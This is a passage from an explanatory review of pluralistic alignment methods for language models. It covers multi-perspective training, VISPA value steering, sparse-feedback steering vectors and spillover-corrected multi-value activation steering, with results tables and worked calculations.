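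This matters for the 2026 results, which come from an adapted version of the benchmark judged by a different Gemini model. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* compares Modular Pluralism with single models trained to present several perspectives. The training rewards an answer mainly for matching reference perspectives and, to a lesser extent, for making its perspectives distinct. The first column of results gives a score out of 100 for how well answers covered the reference perspectives on the paper's own test set.

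| System | Own test set | Adapted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |

Both trained models beat Modular Pluralism on the paper's own test set, which comes from the same source as their training data. On the adapted OvertonBench, the larger model still scored higher than Modular Pluralism, but the smaller one scored lower. Running several models therefore has no clear advantage over training one. GPT-5.4 scored 0.441, less than half of the maximum. This score isn't comparable with the human scores from 2025, so we can't use it to measure how much newer models have improved.

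### Showing several views or adopting the user's

A system that can either present several views or answer from the user's own still has to choose which to do. "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) makes a case for each.

The case for presenting several views is strongest when people want advice. Models often give confident but inconsistent advice, which can influence users' judgments. An answer with several positions encourages users to deliberate, while one steered to the user's profile may confirm what they already think. Someone whose profile rates Security 5 who asks about public surveillance would mostly read about safety, and might never see the privacy argument that could have changed their mind. The tests of Modular Pluralism and Ethos don't measure this risk, because they examine what answers contain, not how they affect users' opinions.

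Adopting the user's view makes more sense when the user has already decided. Someone who wants help writing a letter against a ban doesn't need arguments for the ban. Adopting the user's view also helps people who don't share a model's default views.

Developers also have to decide which perspectives to refuse. Sorensen and colleagues name hate speech as a likely exclusion but warn that the choice can be subjective or arbitrary. Feng and colleagues point out that hateful groups could train their own community model and add it to the system. Value profiles are harder to screen because every Schwartz value is an ordinary human goal. A profile that scores 5 on Power and 1 on Universalism could describe a bigot or someone who is simply ambitious. Refusing harmful answers seems fairer than refusing the profile, though it requires checking each answer.

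Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* that answers presenting every view are inherently long and take no account of the user's intent. A 300-word answer on gun control would have about 50 words for each of the six viewpoints, perhaps too few for anyone to feel represented. Training can make answers even longer. When the reward for distinct perspectives was removed, the trained Qwen models raised their coverage by giving longer and longer answers.

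To limit false balance, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, although they note that language models struggle to express certainty. Listing several views doesn't guarantee that people will weigh them, and Zhong and colleagues warn that people could pick whichever view excuses harmful behaviour.

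## Changing the model's internal activations

Activation steering leaves a model's prompt and weights alone and changes the numbers it computes while it writes.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation (4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B), and passes it to the next layer. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in the space of possible hidden states. If a developer can find the direction for a human value, shifting the hidden states in that direction should make the model's text express the value more.

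The usual way to find a direction is by contrast:

1. The model processes the same questions twice, for example once in the role of an advocate for social justice and once with a neutral prompt.
2. For each question, the developer subtracts the neutral hidden state at a chosen layer from the other one.
3. The developer averages the differences, which removes much of what is specific to single questions, and scales the result to length 1. This is the direction d.

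Later, while the model answers new questions without the role prompt, the developer replaces each hidden state h at that layer with

h′ = h + αd

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the average was (5, 3) with the role and (2, −1) without it. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). With α = 2, adding αd to a hidden state of (1, 1) gives (2.2, 2.6). The later layers work from this new state, and words that suit the role become more likely.

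Changing activations is attractive for value profiles because the strength α is a number that developers can adjust without training. For example, they can add a security direction and a universalism direction in proportions of 70% and 30%, a mix that has no obvious wording in a prompt. The resulting text may not express the values in those proportions.

### One steered comment per value

Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, steer one value at a time, because they found that combining several directions in one answer was unstable and diluted the values. Their system works in three steps:

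1. A small model scores how relevant each of 31 values is to the question and selects the top six. The pool contains the ten Schwartz values, cultural dimensions, moral theories, concepts such as karma and honour, and four concepts from AI safety.
2. Llama 3 8B writes six comments, each steered towards one of these values.
3. A main model combines the comments in the same three ways as in Modular Pluralism.

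By default, VISPA finds a steering direction with a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state the probability that the text expresses a value. The probe learns from pairs of texts that describe the same situation but take opposite stances. The steering direction is the one in which the probe's estimate rises fastest.

The strength is the smallest push that brings the estimate up to a threshold P₀. If the probe's estimate is σ(w·h + b), where w and b are its learned weights, the push has to be

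ε = (log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − (w·h + b)) / |w|

Suppose |w| is 2, the threshold is 88% and w·h + b is −1, so the estimate starts at 27%. Reaching 88% requires raising w·h + b to about 2, so the push is (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. If the estimate is already above the threshold, VISPA adds nothing. The strength adapts to the question, but the threshold is fixed for each value, so users can't ask for security at level 3 instead of 5. VISPA therefore doesn't use the adjustable strength that makes steering attractive for value profiles.

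The table shows results on VITAL, the health benchmark that Zhong and colleagues used for Ethos. Each cell gives the main model's result without VISPA, then with it. Higher is better in every column except the last.

| Main model | Values covered (%) | Value Kaleidoscope accuracy (%) | OpinionQA accuracy (%) | GlobalOpinionQA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 / 35.9 | 34.3 / 49.6 | 48.9 / 50.0 | 0.350 / 0.195 |
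| Gemma 7B | 38.6 / 43.8 | 48.5 / 50.2 | 57.7 / 57.9 | 0.408 / 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 / 36.5 | 66.7 / 58.6 | 61.1 / 48.5 | 0.441 / 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 / 30.7 | 67.7 / 52.6 | 57.6 / 44.3 | 0.329 / 0.210 |
| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 / 35.3 | 19.8 / 41.5 | 47.2 / 37.8 | 0.312 / 0.277 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 / 37.9 | 72.1 / 63.9 | 49.9 / 58.6 | 0.366 / 0.298 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 / 34.9 | 65.6 / 68.7 | 54.5 / 53.3 | 0.374 / 0.271 |

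VISPA improved Overton and distributional pluralism for every main model. It covered more values than Modular Pluralism with all seven models and more than Ethos with five. But Ethos came closer to national opinion than VISPA did with four of the seven.

The results for steerable pluralism are much weaker. VISPA lowered accuracy for three of the seven models on Value Kaleidoscope and four on OpinionQA. With the newer Gemma 3 12B, Value Kaleidoscope accuracy fell from 72.5% to 63.1%. The main model bases its answer on whichever comment best fits the requested perspective, but Value Kaleidoscope contains many more values, rights and duties than the 31 values VISPA covers. A capable main model may do better by working directly from the request than by relying on a small model's comment about a related value.

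The directions matter. When Zheng and colleagues replaced them with random ones, coverage with Llama 3 8B as the main model fell from 30.7% to 12.3%, lower than without any comments. The choice of values matters less for coverage. Averaged over six main models, coverage was 34.7% with six random values from the pool, 36.3% with all ten Schwartz values and 36.7% with VISPA's selection. Selection helped more with matching distributions, where the average distance fell from 0.272 with random values to 0.226 with selected ones. None of these tests had the same small model write its comments from a prompt that named the value, so they can't show whether steering was better than prompting.

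The pool also includes toxicity and harmfulness, which few people hold as values. Harmfulness was among the six selected values for 66% of the coverage questions. If VISPA steers towards harmfulness as it does towards the other values, one of the six comments will often take a view that hardly anyone needs represented.

### Steering with 50 examples

A direction can also come from comments on examples instead of contrasting pairs. *Towards Low-Resource Alignment to Diverse Perspectives with Sparse Feedback* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2025) uses comments on just 50 examples. Legal annotators wrote the comments on hate speech and misinformation, and tuned language models wrote those on survey questions. The model processes each example with and without a comment, such as a note that a post targets a group of people, and the average difference in activations becomes the steering vector.

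They calculate this difference with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a hidden state into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number in the list is more likely to stand for one recognisable feature.

For comparison, they also tested pluralistic decoding, which combines the model's predictions under several comments without changing its activations. If p is the model's prediction without comments and p_a is its prediction with comment a, the combined prediction is proportional to the exponential of

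sum over a of H(p_a) × [(1 + α) log p_a − α log p]

Here α is 0.2 and is unrelated to steering strength. H is entropy, which gives more weight to less certain predictions. The part in square brackets exaggerates whatever the comment changed. If a comment raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 80%, this part alone would raise it to 84%. Unlike steering, pluralistic decoding needs comments on every new question.

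The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, then Gemma 2 9B. The F1 score is 100 if the model flags exactly the right texts, and false alarms and misses both lower it.

| Method | GlobalOpinionQA distance | Hate speech F1 | Misinformation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 0.345 / 0.414 | 15.3 / 36.8 | 16.1 / 12.6 |
| Three examples in the prompt | 0.347 / 0.290 | 33.0 / 46.3 | 7.4 / 5.1 |
| Steering from 50 examples | 0.291 / 0.289 | 30.4 / 21.4 | 16.9 / 17.8 |
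| Pluralistic decoding | 0.245 / 0.239 | 23.7 / 77.7 | 18.7 / 18.9 |

The results for steering are more mixed than the consistent improvement over both prompting baselines that Luo and colleagues describe. Steering brought both models closer to national opinion. On hate speech, it made Gemma considerably worse, and both models did better with three examples in the prompt than with steering. Combining steering with pluralistic decoding didn't help, and increased Gemma's distance from national opinion from 0.289 to 0.318.

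The vectors did carry some information about perspective. The vector for the narrowest legal definition of hate speech, advocating genocide, led Llama to answer "no" most often. But every test scored a choice between fixed answers, so the results don't show whether 50 examples are enough to steer written advice. The method also takes little compute only if someone has already trained an autoencoder for the model. Luo and colleagues say this training can take more compute than efficient forms of tuning.

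### When directions overlap

Steering one value in a profile can change how strongly the answer expresses another. Prompting has a similar problem. *VALUEFLOW* found that a dominant value could weaken another value that the prompt asked the model to express more strongly. With activation steering, developers can measure part of this interference before the model writes anything.

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, add one direction per value:

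h′ = h + α₁d₁ + … + α_Kd_K

Setting each αᵢ to wᵢ, the amount of value i the user wants, works only if the directions are at right angles. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their cosine, dᵢ·dⱼ, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they are identical. The Gram matrix G contains these overlaps for all pairs of values, so G_ij = dᵢ·dⱼ.

Suppose two directions have a cosine of 0.7:

G = [[1, 0.7], [0.7, 1]]

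A user who wants only the first value has w = (1, 0). Adding d₁ moves the hidden state by 1 along the first direction, but also by 0.7 along the second. Pan and colleagues correct this by setting

α = G⁻¹w

which gives 1.96 for the first direction and −1.37 for the second. The movement along the first is now 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1, and along the second it is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0. The correction requires inverting one small matrix and no training.

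The main test used questions about climate change and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards future generations. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cosines between the contrast directions ranged from 0.54 to 0.87. Pan and colleagues think the directions share a large component that makes answers more opinionated in general. The correction removes much of this component, but it requires large coefficients when the cosine is high. At 0.87, the coefficients for two directions would be 4.11 and −3.58, so the intended effect is what remains after two large changes to the activations mostly cancel out.

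### The net steering effect

To check the effect on the text, an LLM judge compared steered and unsteered answers to the same 200 questions and decided which placed more emphasis on a given value. The target effect is how often the steered answer won on the value it was steered towards, with ties counting as half. Spillover is how often it won on the other three values. In both cases, 50% means no change. The net steering effect is

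target effect − spillover

The table gives results without the correction, then with it, for three ways of finding the directions.

| Directions from | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contrast over many questions | 55.2% / 56.8% | 49.4% / 42.9% | 5.9 / 14.0 points |
| Main axis of variation in the contrasts | 53.3% / 57.5% | 49.6% / 49.5% | 3.7 / 7.8 points |
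| A single contrasting pair | 52.1% / 53.4% | 48.2% / 46.9% | 3.2 / 6.4 points |

The rise from 5.9 to 14.0 points is statistically significant, but a target effect of 56.8% is still only slightly better than no change. Most of the improvement comes from the other values, whose win rate fell from 49.4% to 42.9%. These values had hardly changed on average before the correction. The correction unintentionally made the steered answers express them less than the unsteered answers did, even though the movement along their directions was exactly zero.

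This suppression raises the net steering effect. That suits a user who wants one value to stand out, but a user who wants more social justice and no change in the other values would need spillover close to 50%. The other values may have dropped because answers were limited to 256 tokens, so more text about one value left less room for the rest. Separating the directions exactly doesn't guarantee that the values stay separate in the text, because the later layers and the answer's length also affect what the model writes.

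Results also varied between values. The corrected net effect was 23.2 points for social justice but only 2.7 for future ethics, whose direction overlaps heavily with the one for social justice. When Pan and colleagues counted individual judge votes, the target effect for future ethics fell from 55.0% without the correction to 50.9% with it. The correction, which removes the overlap, seems to have also removed most of the steering effect.

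A human check of 240 comparisons only partly supports the judge's results. Annotators chose the steered answer on the target value in 33% of cases with the correction and 15% without it. These rates look low because ties count against the steered answer. On the other values, the rates were 14% with the correction and 12% without it. By the annotators' judgments, the correction strengthened the effect on the target value but did not reduce spillover to the others. The annotators agreed with the judge 70% of the time.

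### Steering against a simple prompt

Pan and colleagues also tested an ordinary instruction, "Please emphasize {value} in your response". It had a net effect of 16.9 points on the same 200 questions, compared with 14.0 for corrected steering. The difference isn't statistically significant, but steering showed no advantage over a one-line prompt.

Better wording made prompting much more effective. On a subset of 50 questions, the same instruction scored 12.6 points, a more detailed one 21.5 and a role prompt 29.2, nearly twice the 15.3 for corrected steering. Pan and colleagues see this variation as a weakness of prompting, because the strength of the effect depends on wording, which can't be adjusted on a numerical scale. But a developer can test a few wordings and keep the best one.

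The contrast directions come from the difference between role prompts and neutral prompts. In a separate test with 20 questions, such role prompts raised the score for their target value by 2.2 points on a ten-point scale and lowered the scores for other values by 0.3 on average. The prompts therefore affected the text fairly specifically, even though the directions derived from them overlap. Averaging the hidden states into one direction per value may lose some of this specificity.

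Steering and prompting work well together. Adding the one-line instruction to corrected steering at half strength gave a net effect of 27.7 points, and text quality was about the same as with full-strength steering alone. At full strength, the combination reached 37.3 points, but the text became less natural. Pan and colleagues didn't combine steering with the role prompt, which scored 29.2 points alone on the smaller subset.

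### Other subjects and larger profiles

The correction also helped in medical ethics, where it raised the net effect from 2.5 to 14.2 points on 50 questions. Most of the gain came from evidence, which rose from −2.7 to 32.6 points. Autonomy improved less, and duties of care got slightly worse.

When more climate values are included, their directions overlap more, and uncorrected steering can fail completely. With eight values, the net effect of steering was −3.5 points without the correction and 9.0 with it. With twelve, it was 6.0 without the correction and 17.8 with it. Each test still steered the model toward only one value, and the others were included so that the correction could protect them.

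The evidence is weaker for steering toward several values at once, which a real profile requires. Pan and colleagues tested five requests, each for two or three values in equal amounts. The average net effect was −2.6 points for steering without the correction, 1.9 points for steering with it, and 6.2 points for a prompt naming the values. The difference between corrected and uncorrected steering wasn't statistically significant.

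The correction made steering worse when the requested values were very similar. For social justice and future ethics together, uncorrected steering scored 15.5 points and corrected steering scored 3.5. If those were the only two directions, the correction would keep the balance between them and change only the overall strength. Steering presumably got worse because the correction also cancels the push on the remaining values, which overlap with both.

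This is value complexity in another form. Values that people tend to hold together probably have overlapping directions, so a profile that ranks both security and conformity highly could run into the same problem. Pan and colleagues suggest a weaker correction for such requests,

α = (G + βI)⁻¹w

where I is the identity matrix and a larger β brings the coefficients closer to uncorrected steering. They haven't tested whether it improves the answers. Any such correction also treats overlap as a purely geometric matter. It can't work out that security should outweigh self-direction on one question and matter less on another.

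### Strength, text quality and access

None of these studies shows that adjusting a number can control how strongly an answer expresses a value. Pan and colleagues tested single values and equal mixtures, but not unequal mixtures, such as 0.7 of one value and 0.3 of another. They also don't claim that slightly different weights produce reliably different answers.

Their closest test varied α from 15 to 45 on 20 questions. With the correction, the target effect rose from 71% to 80%, though not at every step. A higher win rate means the judge noticed the value more often, which isn't the same as moving from level 3 to level 4. The net effect of uncorrected steering also rose with strength, from −0.6 to 11.7 points, although Pan and colleagues argue that more strength doesn't help. At α = 26, corrected spillover was 63.3% in this test but 42.9% in the main test, so this test's figures are only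 a rough guide.

The same push can also have very different effects on different questions. When Pan and colleagues measured how small changes in α affected value scores, the standard deviation across questions was almost twelve times the average effect. Corrected steering worked much better on questions that already involved the target value (21.5 points) than on others (8.2 points). A developer might therefore need a different α for each question to produce the same emphasis.

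Stronger pushes also damage the text, because they move hidden states away from those that occurred in training. At the strengths Pan and colleagues used, fluency fell only slightly, from 4.16 to 4.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. In VISPA, the damage depended on how Zheng and colleagues found the directions. With the default probes, 0.7% of comments were gibberish and 17.3% were repetitive. With directions from simple averaging, 11.9% were gibberish. Pan and colleagues also tried contrastive decoding as an alternative, but it produced only repeated fragments. Pluralistic decoding adapts the same technique, so its good results on fixed answers may not carry over to longer text.

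Activation steering requires access to a model's hidden states, so users of closed commercial models can't apply it themselves. VISPA partly avoids this limitation by steering a small open model and passing its comments to a closed one, but the closed model then selects what to keep.

The three studies steered models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than most leading commercial models. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the larger of the two Llama models, Llama-3.1-8B, gained less than the smaller one. The correction raised the net effect of the contrast directions in the larger model from 1.0 to 3.4 points according to the main text, or from 1.2 to 4.0 according to the detailed results. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size, improved more, from 2.5 to 7.2 points, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.
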